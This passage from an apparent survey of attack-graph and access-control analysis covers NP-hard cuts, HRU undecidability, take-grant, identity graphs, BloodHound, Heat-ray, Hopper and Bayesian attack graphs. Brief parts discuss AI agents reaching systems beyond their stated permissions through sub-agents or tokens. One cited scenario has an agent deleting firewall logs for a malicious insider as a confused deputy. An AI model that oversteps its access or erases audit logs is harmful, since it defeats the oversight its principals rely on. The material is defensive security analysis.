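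When an attack step has several requirements, the defender can block it by denying the attacker any one of them. Suppose there are a hundred routes to the payroll records, each requiring a different set of stolen keys, and the company can protect keys one by one. To block every route, it must protect at least one key in each set. Finding the fewest keys that will do this is the hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

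Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019) describe the same contrast in *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems*. Well-known algorithms can handle graphs in which any one input is enough, but the problem is NP-complete for graphs that also contain steps needing several inputs together. Their graphs show what the parts of an industrial plant need in order to work, so here it is the attacker who looks for a cut. In a small example, a controller needs data from a second program and from either of two sensors. Disabling the controller would take 10 units of effort, disabling the second program 5, and disabling both sensors less than 5. The cut that takes the least effort therefore has two parts, even though disabling one part would have been enough.

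NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to analyze. Barrère and colleagues turned their graphs into logical formulas and used a solver that handled networks with thousands of nodes in seconds.

*Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner et al., 2002) had already proved that finding the smallest set of attack steps to remove is NP-complete. The paper uses state graphs, where every arrow leaves a single state. Min-cut is easy to compute on such graphs, but it doesn't solve this problem because one step can appear on many arrows. In the state graph of the S-M-K-T example, step a appears on two arrows, one for an attacker who doesn't yet have K and one for an attacker who does. A standard min-cut program treats these arrows as unrelated and returns a cut of two, although the defender can remove both by blocking step a once.

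Zhang and Tang (2019), in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps*, study the version of the problem in which each arrow has a label and the defender removes all arrows with a chosen label at once. This version arises whenever one measure removes many steps, for instance when an update fixes the same flaw on fifty machines. Zhang and Tang credit Jha and colleagues with proving that it is NP-hard (at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem), so the smallest set of measures can be hard to find even if every step has only one requirement.

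Administrators can settle for a small cut instead of the smallest one. Jha and colleagues propose a greedy method that repeatedly removes the step found in the most remaining attacks. They prove that the resulting cut is at most H(k) times the size of the smallest, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and k is the number of attacks that contain the most common step. H(k) grows slowly, but k can be enormous. If an attack has 20 optional steps, the attacker can choose from more than a million combinations, and the guarantee weakens to a factor of about 14. Zhang and Tang cite a proof that, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, the worst-case error of any fast method must grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

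A simpler approach is to start with a large cut and restore steps one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the target protected. The resulting cut contains no unnecessary step, but it may not be the smallest. In the S-M-K-T example, an administrator could end up with b and c removed. Restoring either would expose T, but removing a alone would also have protected it.

### The undecidability of safety

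The S-M-K-T calculation uses a fixed list of facts, but the list can grow because people and programs keep creating files, opening accounts and passing rights to one another. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied how far rights can spread in such a system.

An access matrix is a table of permissions, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might have rights over. Each cell lists the rights that one user or program has over one thing. In this model, a system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying users and files. In one example, a user named Sam creates two files, becomes their owner, and gives another user, Joe, the right to run one and read the other.

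A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. A configuration is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every system and configuration.

The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The proof represents the tape as a chain of users, each of whom owns the next. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in one square of the tape, and an extra right shows where the machine is and what state it is in. Commands imitate the machine's moves, creating another user whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state, no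 algorithm can decide safety in general.

Despite this result, an engineer may still be able to prove that one configuration of one system is safe. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". But they also show that for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can judge every configuration, so writing a separate checker for each system would not solve the problem.

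A real computer has limited storage, so its table can't grow forever and the question is decidable in principle. Answering it can still be impractical. Even when commands can't create anything, the problem is "complete in polynomial space", a class that Harrison and colleagues say probably requires exponential time. An attack graph avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of facts and assuming that rights never disappear.

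An administrator usually asks a narrower question, such as whether one account could ever read one file. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is also undecidable. Others had already asserted this, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no earlier proof.

Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the 1976 paper. One concerned the algorithm for single-operation commands, whose proof ignored deletions on the assumption that they could never help a right leak. But under the paper's definition, a right leaks whenever a command enters it in a cell that lacked it just before, so deleting a right and putting it back counts as a leak. They supplied a corrected proof, and the original conclusion about the problem's difficulty still holds. They also suggested that the intended question was probably whether a right could appear where it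 was absent at the start.

### The take-grant model

Other researchers looked for a system with rules simple enough to analyse. The take-grant model draws users and files as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph:

- Take: a user with the "take" right over someone or something can acquire any right it has.
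- Grant: a user with the "grant" right over someone or something can pass it any right the user has.
- Create: a user can create a new user or file and receive any rights over it.
- Remove: a user can give up rights over someone or something.

Rights can travel against the direction of the arrows. Suppose Ana has the "grant" right over Ben's account, so she can give him rights but can't take any from him, and Ben can read the payroll file. Ana creates a new object over which she has both "take" and "grant", and gives Ben the "grant" right over it. Ben gives the object his right to read the file. Ana then takes that right from the object and can read the file herself.

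This two-way movement makes the general question easy to answer. In a graph that contains only users, one user can obtain another's right exactly when a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Files can't act on their own, so a chain that passes through them must follow certain patterns, but a program can still check for these efficiently.

Lipton and Snyder published the test for the users-only case in 1977. Snyder notes that both tests run in linear time, or in proportion to the number of points plus the number of arrows. This holds even though users can create new users and files without limit. The general problem is undecidable because it allows any set of commands, whereas the take-grant model has only these four rules. This restriction means the model can't express many real policies, such as a rule that a right is valid only during office hours.

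The linear-time test also assumes that every user cooperates. Snyder therefore defines theft as obtaining a right when nobody who had it at the start will grant it. A thief must be able to acquire the "take" right over someone who has the wanted right. The victim may help by accident, such as when tricked into granting some other right. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of users who must act for a right to reach a particular person. An administrator may worry less about a route that needs five conspirators than about one that needs two.

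### Claims that an account "cannot reach" something

In an ordinary attack graph, a reviewer can verify that a target is unreachable by taking the set of everything the attacker can reach and checking each step once to confirm that none leads outside it. In the S-M-K-T example, the attacker can reach only S and K after step a is removed. Step d yields only K, and steps b and c both require M, so the attacker can't reach T from S by the listed steps. An omitted step could still make the claim false.

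If users can change permissions themselves, proving that a configuration is safe may be much harder. To show that an account can obtain a right, an auditor only has to list the commands that lead there. Harrison and colleagues think it likely that, even for single-operation commands, no comparable method guarantees a short proof of safety. An auditor who tries a thousand command sequences and finds no leak has ruled out only those sequences. Ruling out the rest requires either reasoning about all of them or restricting the system enough to make an exhaustive check possible.

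A company might say that its coding agent's service account can't reach the customer database, but mean only that the account's own permissions don't include it. The agent might still reach the database through a chain of other accounts or systems. To rule that out, the company has to specify what access the agent starts with and how rights can change afterwards. For example, if the agent can start sub-agents or issue tokens, an analysis that fixes the list of accounts and credentials in advance may miss a route.

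The claim also depends on who might help. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted users from the table before testing whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer is often trivially yes, because the owner of a file can always share it. This makes sense if those users won't pass the right on. But if the company removes an AI agent from the table because it trusts the agent, the test won't account for any right that the agent could give away.

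## Lateral movement and privilege escalation between accounts

Many intruders log in with a stolen credential and use whatever that account can reach to obtain the next one, without ever exploiting a software flaw. Push Security, a security vendor, describes breaches in which criminals used stolen credentials to log in to user accounts on Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, and copied the data companies kept there. The vendor argues that such simple methods can do as much harm as attacks that exploit flaws or install malware.

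Intruders sometimes move through several accounts. SpecterOps (2025) describes how the group Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials and moved between systems until it had administrator rights over a whole Windows domain. Weak login policies then helped it cross into the victim's cloud accounts. According to SpecterOps, products that manage access rights couldn't have stopped this, because they track the rights a company explicitly grants but miss the routes those rights create when combined. SpecterOps sells software that finds such routes, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

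The routes exist partly because computers act on behalf of their users. When an employee logs in, the computer receives the authority to open files and contact other machines as that employee, so it doesn't have to keep asking for a password. Anyone who controls the computer can use the same authority. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) point out in *Heat-ray* that identity services normally work this way, and that an intruder who uses this authority isn't exploiting a fault in them.

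### Identity graphs

An identity graph shows which accounts, groups, machines and roles can control one another. A role is a set of rights that an account can take on for a particular job. Formally, the graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of these entities and E ⊆ V × V contains the pair (u, v) when whoever controls u can also control v or use its rights.

Suppose a technician named Dana logs in to the reception desk's computer to fix a printer. Dana belongs to the support group, which administers the payroll server. The graph then contains this path:

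reception computer → Dana's account → support group → payroll server

Someone who controls the reception computer could follow the path to the payroll server. Each arrow exists for a sensible reason, and three different people may have been responsible for them. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) gives a similar example from the cloud. An account that builds software can change a program that runs under a more powerful role, and that role can take on another role that reaches the live systems. No single policy gives the first account access to those systems.

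Many rights don't create an arrow. For example, a clerk who can read a document has no control over the person who wrote it. BloodHound, a program that draws identity graphs, calls a relation "traversable" if control of the first item gives enough control of the second to use the second's own rights. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a service desk that is allowed to reset Bob's password and could therefore log in as Bob. Some arrows depend on behaviour as well as rights. In the payroll example, the first arrow exists because Dana logged in at reception, while the other two come from settings that may stay the same for years.

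An identity graph is a simple kind of attack graph in which each step has one requirement. This makes it easy to compute what an attacker can reach and the smallest set of arrows to remove to protect one target. But some steps need two things at once. If the payroll server requires a code from Dana's phone as well as her login, a single arrow can't represent both. An analyst must either leave the arrow in and overstate the danger or remove it and assume that nobody will ever get the code.

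### Sideways and upward movement

Security engineers often distinguish sideways movement between accounts at the same level of privilege, such as two sales clerks' accounts, from upward movement, such as from a clerk's account to an administrator's.

The distinction between lateral movement and privilege escalation is less clear when one compares the accounts' actual rights. Let R(u) be the set of rights that account u has. A move from u to v is clearly upward if R(v) contains everything in R(u) and more. But two clerks in different branches may each have files that the other can't open, so neither set contains the other. They are at the same level only because the company ranks their jobs equally. An intruder who holds both accounts has R(u) ∪ R(v), which is more than either clerk has. An administrator may also log in to the second clerk's computer, in which case a lateral move there can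 lead to the administrator's account.

A shared service account makes the labels even harder to apply. Suppose the sales and personnel teams produce weekly reports with the same service account, which can read both sales figures and staff records. A sales analyst uses it to read a colleague's salary. This looks like lateral movement, since the account can't change anything or administer any machine. It is also privilege escalation, because the company never meant the analyst to read staff records. Arguably, the analyst hasn't moved at all, having received the credential for ordinary work. Whichever label is used, the identity graph has the same arrows from the analyst to the service account and from there to the staff records. The company can break the route by giving each team its own account.

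### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that uses its own rights for the purposes of a less privileged caller. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging information. When one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over the records.

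The user destroyed a file that they had no right to touch, which is the kind of harm that limits on privilege are supposed to prevent. They did this without moving between accounts, in the sense that they never logged in as the compiler and the compiler gained no new rights.

An identity graph represents this case badly. An arrow from the user to the compiler would imply that the user could do anything the compiler could, but the user could only choose where one kind of output went. Without the arrow, the graph would show no path from the user to the billing file.

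Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its caller and its own permission, and being unable to specify which one to use for a given request. A check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. Banning output to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

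Hardy recommends using capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing records couldn't direct any output to them. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system relied on capabilities. He admits that some systems ended up worse off when they merely added capabilities to older mechanisms. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

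AI agents can be confused deputies too. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, an agent deleted firewall logs for a malicious insider. If the insider had no right to delete them, the agent was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

### The privilege graph

Dacier and Deswarte described an early form of identity graph in *Privilege Graph* (1994). They wanted a practical way to answer Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's safety question of whether a right can ever spread to someone who shouldn't have it. They noticed that people often hand over many rights at once. For instance, a novice who runs an expert's configuration file gives the expert a way to use most of the novice's rights. This may even improve security, since the expert is more likely to choose safe settings, but the novice then depends on the expert's honesty.

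Each node in their graph is a set of privileges, which may be only part of what one user has. An arrow from N₁ to N₂ means that anyone who can obtain N₁ can also obtain N₂. Formally, for every user U,

N₁ ⊆ M(U) ⇒ N₂ ⊆ M(U),

where M(U) is the set of all privileges that U could ever obtain. A program doesn't have to compute M(U). It adds nodes and arrows by applying the system's rules for passing on rights, then looks for a path from what a user has now to the privilege in question.

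Dacier and Deswarte's main example shows why it helps to split up a user's rights. In simplified form, Ana can acquire Ben's rights to read certain files but not his rights to change them. Ben can acquire Cara's rights to do both. Ana can therefore read Cara's files through Ben but can't change them. A graph with one node per person would show a path from Ana to Ben to Cara and wrongly suggest that Ana could change Cara's files.

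The method also saves work. A node can have a description such as "every payroll file that Ben can read", which remains correct when Ben gains access to another file. In one of Dacier and Deswarte's examples, each of n users can pass on r kinds of right over m files. A standard access matrix then takes n · r · m · (n − 1) steps to fill in, whereas the privilege graph takes 2 · n · r · (n − 1). The graph needs fewer steps by a factor of m/2, or 500 if each user has a thousand files. This saving depends on the rights that users pass on being different from the ones the rules check, and on the sets of privileges overlapping as little as possible.

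Dacier and Deswarte had already tried a prototype on Unix systems. They suggested weighting each arrow by how difficult the transfer is, and raising an alarm when someone appeared to be moving along a path toward a sensitive target.

### Heat-ray

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, all at Microsoft, applied an identity graph to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They were concerned about an attack they named the "identity snowball", in which an intruder who controls one machine uses the authority of the people logged in there to control other machines, then does the same from those. They knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large company, although a partly automated one had spread across several institutions in 2004.

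The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million arrows of only four kinds.

| Part of the graph | Number |
|---|---|
| Machines | 197,631 |
| Accounts | 91,563 |
| Groups | 62,725 |
| Logins (machine → account) | 130,796 |
| Group memberships (account → group) | 3,695,878 |
| Administrator rights of accounts (account → machine) | 309,182 |
| Administrator rights of groups (group → machine) | 380,320 |

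The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could have gone on to control more than 1,000 others. (The paper doesn't give exact figures above 1,000, for reasons of confidentiality.)

This calculation ignores the times of the logins, in effect assuming that people will keep logging in to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that no login would recur and that each would give an intruder only a moment's opportunity. From the median starting machine, the intruder could still control over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

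#### Choosing which rights to remove

A minimum cut protects a chosen target, but Dunagan and colleagues didn't want to choose one. They thought it unacceptable for a company to lose control of thousands of ordinary desktops, even if its most valuable servers stayed safe. Heat-ray therefore looks for a "sparsest cut", a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. It tries to minimise

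cost of the arrows removed ÷ number of pairs of machines separated.

In a company with 1,000 machines, removing two arrows might make one desktop unreachable from the other 999, which separates 999 pairs. Removing ten arrows might stop anyone in one half of the company from reaching the other, which separates 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. If every arrow is equally hard to remove, the second cut separates about fifty times as many pairs for the same effort.

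Finding the best such cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray uses an estimate. It samples up to 1,000 starting points and counts how many of the shortest routes cross each arrow. This took just under a minute on the full graph.

Some arrows have to stay because people need them for their work. Heat-ray proposes 900 removals at a time to an administrator, each covering a single arrow or a group of related ones. The administrator accepts or rejects them, and the program uses the answers to estimate how much trouble other removals would cause. It bases these estimates on twelve simple properties of each arrow, such as how many accounts and machines connect to either end.

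#### Results

After one round, the number of starting machines that could lead to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 in 1,000 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41, a 96% reduction. The ten rounds took less than three hours, and the reviewer accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 suggestions.

The first round consisted of 9 changes to the rights of large groups and 69 to automated scripts. On some machines, groups with thousands of members had administrator rights. The scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, so an intruder on any of those machines could have used that account to control the rest. From the third round on, most changes restricted where powerful accounts could log in. Administrators kept their rights but used them from fewer machines.

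Simpler rules did much worse, although Dunagan and colleagues allowed each one as many suggestions of the relevant kind as Heat-ray had made.

| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still led to over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Powerful accounts may log in to only one machine | over 776 |
| Groups with many members and many machines lose administrator rights | over 503 |
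| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

Taking administrator rights away from the largest groups, an even simpler rule, achieved little because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had any. Learning from the reviewer's answers helped less consistently. A version of Heat-ray that treated all removals as equally burdensome did almost as well as the full version in the first two rounds, when the worst problems were obvious. In the next six rounds, the number of dangerous starting machines it left was on average 21% higher.

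These results come from one organisation, and they describe what an intruder could do on the graph after the changes. Dunagan and colleagues judged the suggestions by guidelines they had developed with administrators. One guideline was to treat any account that logged in to more than ten machines as a script, which must sometimes have been wrong. The graph also leaves out software flaws and every kind of control beyond the four in the table, so 41 probably understates the remaining danger.

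### BloodHound

BloodHound brought identity graphs into everyday security work. Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder, who were penetration testers, released it in August 2016. It analyses Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users, groups and computers. Their *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016) gives an example in which Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's. Bob is therefore effectively an administrator on Mary's computer too, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

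The first version had three types of node (users, groups and computers) and three types of arrow. A user or group could be a member of a group or administer a computer, and a computer could have a user logged in. These are nearly the same relations as Heat-ray's. In the 2017 talk *BloodHound*, Robbins credits the Microsoft paper and a project from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, as earlier work. Robbins says Microsoft dropped Heat-ray because it couldn't find a way to make money from it, but Robbins was an outsider and gives no source.

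The creators had previously searched for such paths by hand. In SpecterOps' *Episode 13* (2026), a podcast for the program's tenth anniversary, Schroeder recalls spending days or weeks building a path of eight or ten steps. Most people in the field managed one or two steps. Robbins explained the problem to a friend, who replied that it was elementary graph theory. A standard shortest-path algorithm could do in moments what the team had been doing with spreadsheets. Robbins said in 2017 that a process that once took two and a half weeks now took an hour.

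BloodHound has a narrower purpose than Heat-ray. It finds a route from one place to another, typically from an ordinary computer to an account that administers the whole network, whereas Heat-ray is designed to limit how far an intruder can go from anywhere. A short route is easy to understand and act on, but a company that closes the shortest route to its most powerful accounts may still have thousands of desktops that an intruder can move between.

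Any ordinary user of the directory could collect nearly all the information BloodHound needed, so an intruder with one stolen login could draw much the same map as the company's own staff. Robbins quotes John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." BloodHound saved attackers the labour of finding routes that, as its makers point out, already existed. Until then, defenders could count on that labour to slow intruders down and give them away. Companies later began using BloodHound to find and remove these routes, and by July 2026 its commercial edition also covered several cloud services and some AI agents.

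### Detecting lateral movement from logins

An identity graph shows where an intruder could go, but a company also needs to detect one who is already moving through its network. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that uses login records from Dropbox, the file-storage company. Each node in the detector's graph is a machine, and each arrow is a single login from one machine to another, labelled with the time and the account used.

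A login can look harmless by itself. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop and uses her account to log in to a server, obtains Bob's credentials there, and uses them to log in to a second server. The record of the second login shows only that Bob's account went from one server to another, which Bob may do every week. Hopper works backward from each login to earlier ones that could have led to it, within the company's maximum session length. It identifies the person whose machine started the path, in this case Alice, as the "causal user".

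Two features make a path suspicious:

- At least one login uses credentials that don't belong to the causal user.
- The path reaches a machine that the causal user couldn't access with their own credentials.

The records don't show who is entitled to use which machine. Hopper therefore treats a machine as off limits if the causal user hasn't logged in to it recently, usually in the past 30 days. This rule is cautious and will sometimes be wrong when an employee takes on a new task.

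A path with both features triggers an alert when the change of credentials is clear. Often it isn't, because both Alice and Bob have recently used the first server and either could have made the next login. Hopper then measures how unusual the path is in three ways: how rare the logins before the change are, how rare the later ones are, and how rarely past paths have connected the first machine to the last. For each measure, it computes the share of past paths that were less unusual, then multiplies the three shares. A path more unusual than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three measures would score 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The company decides how many of the highest-scoring paths its staff can examine.

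#### Data and detection rate

The records covered 784 million successful logins among 2,327 machines from January 2019 to April 2020. Most of these logins were by-products of how Windows keeps records, or routine exchanges between programs. Filtering left about 3.5 million logins for Hopper to examine, less than half a percent of the total.

Dropbox knew of no real intruder who had moved through its network in this period. The data included one exercise by Dropbox's red team, and Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated attacks that started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some simulated intruders spread as widely as possible, some went for the most valuable servers, and some stopped once they reached a machine that the employee couldn't use. Many tried to blend in with ordinary activity.

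Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), including the red team's. Of the 18 it missed, nine involved incorrect records about machines or their owners, and nine followed routes that employees also used. When Ho and colleagues allowed the best earlier detector about as many false alarms as Hopper, it found only 156 attacks. It found 309 only when they allowed almost eight times as many false alarms.

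Hopper produced 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. That is 0.12% of the logins it examined, and a small team could investigate them. But apart from the simulated attacks, the team would have found only one exercise by its own colleagues in that time. Setting up laptops for new owners caused about two-fifths of the false alarms in which the change of credentials had seemed clear.

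The detection rate also depends on what the simulated intruders did. Like the red team, they all moved by logging in, and many continued until they reached a machine outside the employee's access, which is one of the two features Hopper looks for. The red team otherwise had more freedom. Hopper ranked its path as the most suspicious of that day, but one success is little evidence of how often Hopper would catch a skilled person.

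#### What counts as normal

Hopper relies on employees logging in under their own names, to machines they have permission to use. It also works best when they go directly to the server they need and use only a few machines. Dropbox fits this description well. More than 90% of its machines received logins from ten or fewer others, and the company worked to limit each employee's access. Ho and colleagues warn that in a company where many people have broad rights, an intruder might not need new credentials, so the path would lack the first feature. They think such a company would gain more from reducing those rights than from any detector.

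Service accounts routinely violate the first assumption. An employee who runs a script to test a new version of the software may log in to the test machines under an account made for testing. Hopper treats this as a change of credentials, and it happened about 42,000 times in the data. Hopper ignores such logins once the company's security staff have confirmed that the account has no wide or powerful access. An account for a script that only starts tests can easily meet that condition, but one for an AI agent with access to code, documents and cloud services probably can't.

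## Likelihood, effort and unknown flaws

An attacker could reach payroll records through five difficult steps, or other records through one weak password. An administrator who has time to protect only one set needs to know which the attacker is more likely to reach. Most researchers who study this assign a probability to each step. Others estimate how much work the attacker would have to do, or count how many undiscovered flaws the attacker would need.

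### Combining probabilities

*An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) gives each step e a probability p(e), the share of attackers who can and will take the step once they have everything it requires. A step may have a low probability because few attackers have the skill for it or because few would notice it.

The overall probability P of getting somewhere follows from two rules. If a step requires two facts, the attacker must obtain both and then succeed at the step:

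P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂).

If either of two steps yields a fact, the probabilities add, minus the overlap, so that nobody who could do both counts twice:

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

Wang and colleagues applied these rules to a network with a file server and a database server. The eight steps had probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and the chance that an attacker would gain full control of the database server was 0.087. They argue that an administrator would much rather have this one number than eight separate ones.

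The rules can give wrong results when routes share a step, as in the S-M-K-T example. An attacker who controls the file server (step a) can take the payroll records directly (step b) or open an encrypted backup (step c) with a key from step d. Suppose the probabilities are a = 0.5, b = 0.4, c = 0.6 and d = 1.

The direct route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the backup route with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3. Both routes need step a, where half of all attackers fail. For the other half, the chance that b or c works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. Treating the routes as independent would wrongly give 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44.

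Matthews, Mace and colleagues point out in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) that the simple rules are exact only if no routes split and later rejoin. The error can be large. If ten routes all began with step a, which has probability 0.5, and each then needed its own step with probability 0.4, the simple rules would put the chance that at least one route succeeds at 0.89, but the true figure would be just under 0.5.

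### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network avoids this error by keeping track of which facts depend on which. Each fact is a variable that is either true or false, and a table gives its probability for every combination of the facts it depends on. The table for the payroll records is:

| Attacker controls the file server (M) | Attacker has the key (K) | Probability of getting the records (T) |
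|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.76 |

The probability of any complete set of answers is the product of the matching table entries:

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × p(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ),

where the parents of a fact are the facts it depends on. Adding up every set in which T is true gives 0.38.

Tayouri and colleagues trace Bayesian attack graphs to a 2005 paper by Liu and Man. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) uses these graphs to assess risks during an attack and to choose countermeasures.

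These graphs are useful during an attack because new evidence changes the estimates. If an alarm confirms that an intruder controls the file server, the probability that the intruder will reach the payroll records rises from 0.38 to 0.76. Evidence about a later step also changes the estimate for an earlier one. If an attack has ended and the records are known to be safe, the probability that the intruder ever controlled the file server falls from 0.5 to about 0.19.

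*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a small company network whose database server had a 79.9% chance of compromise. That chance rose to 84.8% after an alarm on the mail server. Fixing the flaw that led from the mail server to the database would then reduce it to 24.2%.

Researchers disagree about what probability to assign to the attacker's starting position. Poolsappasit and colleagues let the administrator set it below 1, to reflect beliefs about the attacker's abilities or intentions. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, set it to 1, because an attacker always controls their own machine. They showed that with a starting value of 0.7, evidence of an intrusion in one place raised the estimated probability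 of compromise everywhere, even on a route the intruder might never have tried, which they call misleading. The increase is reasonable if 0.7 was the chance that anyone was attacking, since the evidence shows that someone is, but it is much harder to interpret if 0.7 was meant as an average level of skill.

Exact calculation is NP-hard. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that listing every combination for a graph of 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. A better exact method let them handle hundreds of nodes. In 2016 they used an approximate method. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, and its typical error was below 0.03. They tested both methods on artificial graphs, partly because few real ones were available.

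Another difficulty is that MulVAL's rules can form cycles, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Wang and colleagues handle cycles by counting each attacker only the first time they reach a given point. Matthews and colleagues warn that deleting arrows to break the cycles can confuse a person who later examines the graph by hand. Their method leaves the graph intact and can handle 15,000 nodes, which they equate to at least 750 machines with five flaws each.

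### Where the probabilities come from

Wang and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities by asking experts or converting published severity scores. These scores usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates known flaws on a scale up to 10. In a 2016 example, Muñoz-González and colleagues took the part of the score that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit and divided it by 10. They lowered any result of 1.0 to 0.95, since a probability of 1 would mean the attacker had already succeeded.

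These scores are a weak basis for estimating likelihood. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that CVSS is meant to measure a flaw's impact, not the chance that someone will exploit it, and that researchers use it "in the absence of better indicators". They consider the ease-of-exploitation part more suitable than the whole score, but it still ignores the attacker's skill, knowledge and tools. CVSS also covers only flaws, so it has no score for the chance that an employee will paste a password into a meeting invitation.

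Muñoz-González and colleagues reply that administrators use the probabilities to decide what to fix first, so the order matters more than the exact values. This argument holds only if the errors are too small to change the order. In the S-M-K-T example, blocking c would reduce the risk from 0.38 to 0.2, while blocking b would reduce it only to 0.3. If the estimates for b and c were swapped, the administrator would block the less dangerous step.

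### Assumptions about the attacker

In their two papers, Muñoz-González and colleagues state several assumptions that they describe as common in the field:

- All attackers have the same skills and preferences.
- The probability of each step stays constant during an attack.
- Exploiting one flaw doesn't change the chance of exploiting another, or of exploiting the same flaw on another machine.
- Nobody uses zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker and the defender), tricks employees or attacks from inside.
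- The machines, connections and flaws don't change during the analysis.

Assuming constant probabilities is fairly harmless if the analyst updates them regularly. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that the probabilities usually change over days or weeks, so recalculating them is simpler than building time into the model.

Assuming that flaws are independent can badly distort the results. Suppose fifty machines have the same flaw and one attacker in ten knows how to exploit it. An attacker without that knowledge will fail on all fifty, so the chance of losing at least one machine is 10%. A model that treats the fifty attempts as independent gives a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

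Attackers also vary widely in ability. Holm and Helgeson's *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* compared four programs that imitate human attackers, using 1,700 hours of tests in a cyber range (a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises). One program compromised 97% of the machines on average, another 7% and a third none. A single probability per step can't describe all three. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that an analyst could use a different set of probabilities for each type of attacker, but the analyst would need to know which types to expect.

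An analyst can easily add zero-days, deception and insiders to an attack graph by drawing an extra route to each fact, but choosing a probability for that route is harder. Muñoz-González and colleagues found no method in the literature except asking the administrator for a subjective estimate. A graph that leaves out insiders also leaves out anyone who attacks from a legitimate account, including an AI agent.

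### Effort

An attacker who fails at a step can often try again, so the work a step takes may describe its difficulty better than a single chance of success. In 1999 Deswarte, Rodolphe Ortalo and Mohamed Kaâniche used difficulty weights on the arrows of the privilege graph to estimate the average effort an attacker would need to reach a target.

Attackers can be modelled with or without memory. After each success, an attacker without memory considers only the steps available from its new position. An attacker with memory can also try any step it left unfinished at earlier positions.

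If step i takes an average effort of tᵢ, its success rate is 1/tᵢ. In the usual model, an attacker who pursues several steps at once needs an average effort of

1 ÷ (1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + …)

before the first one succeeds. The chance that a particular step succeeds first is its share of the total rate.

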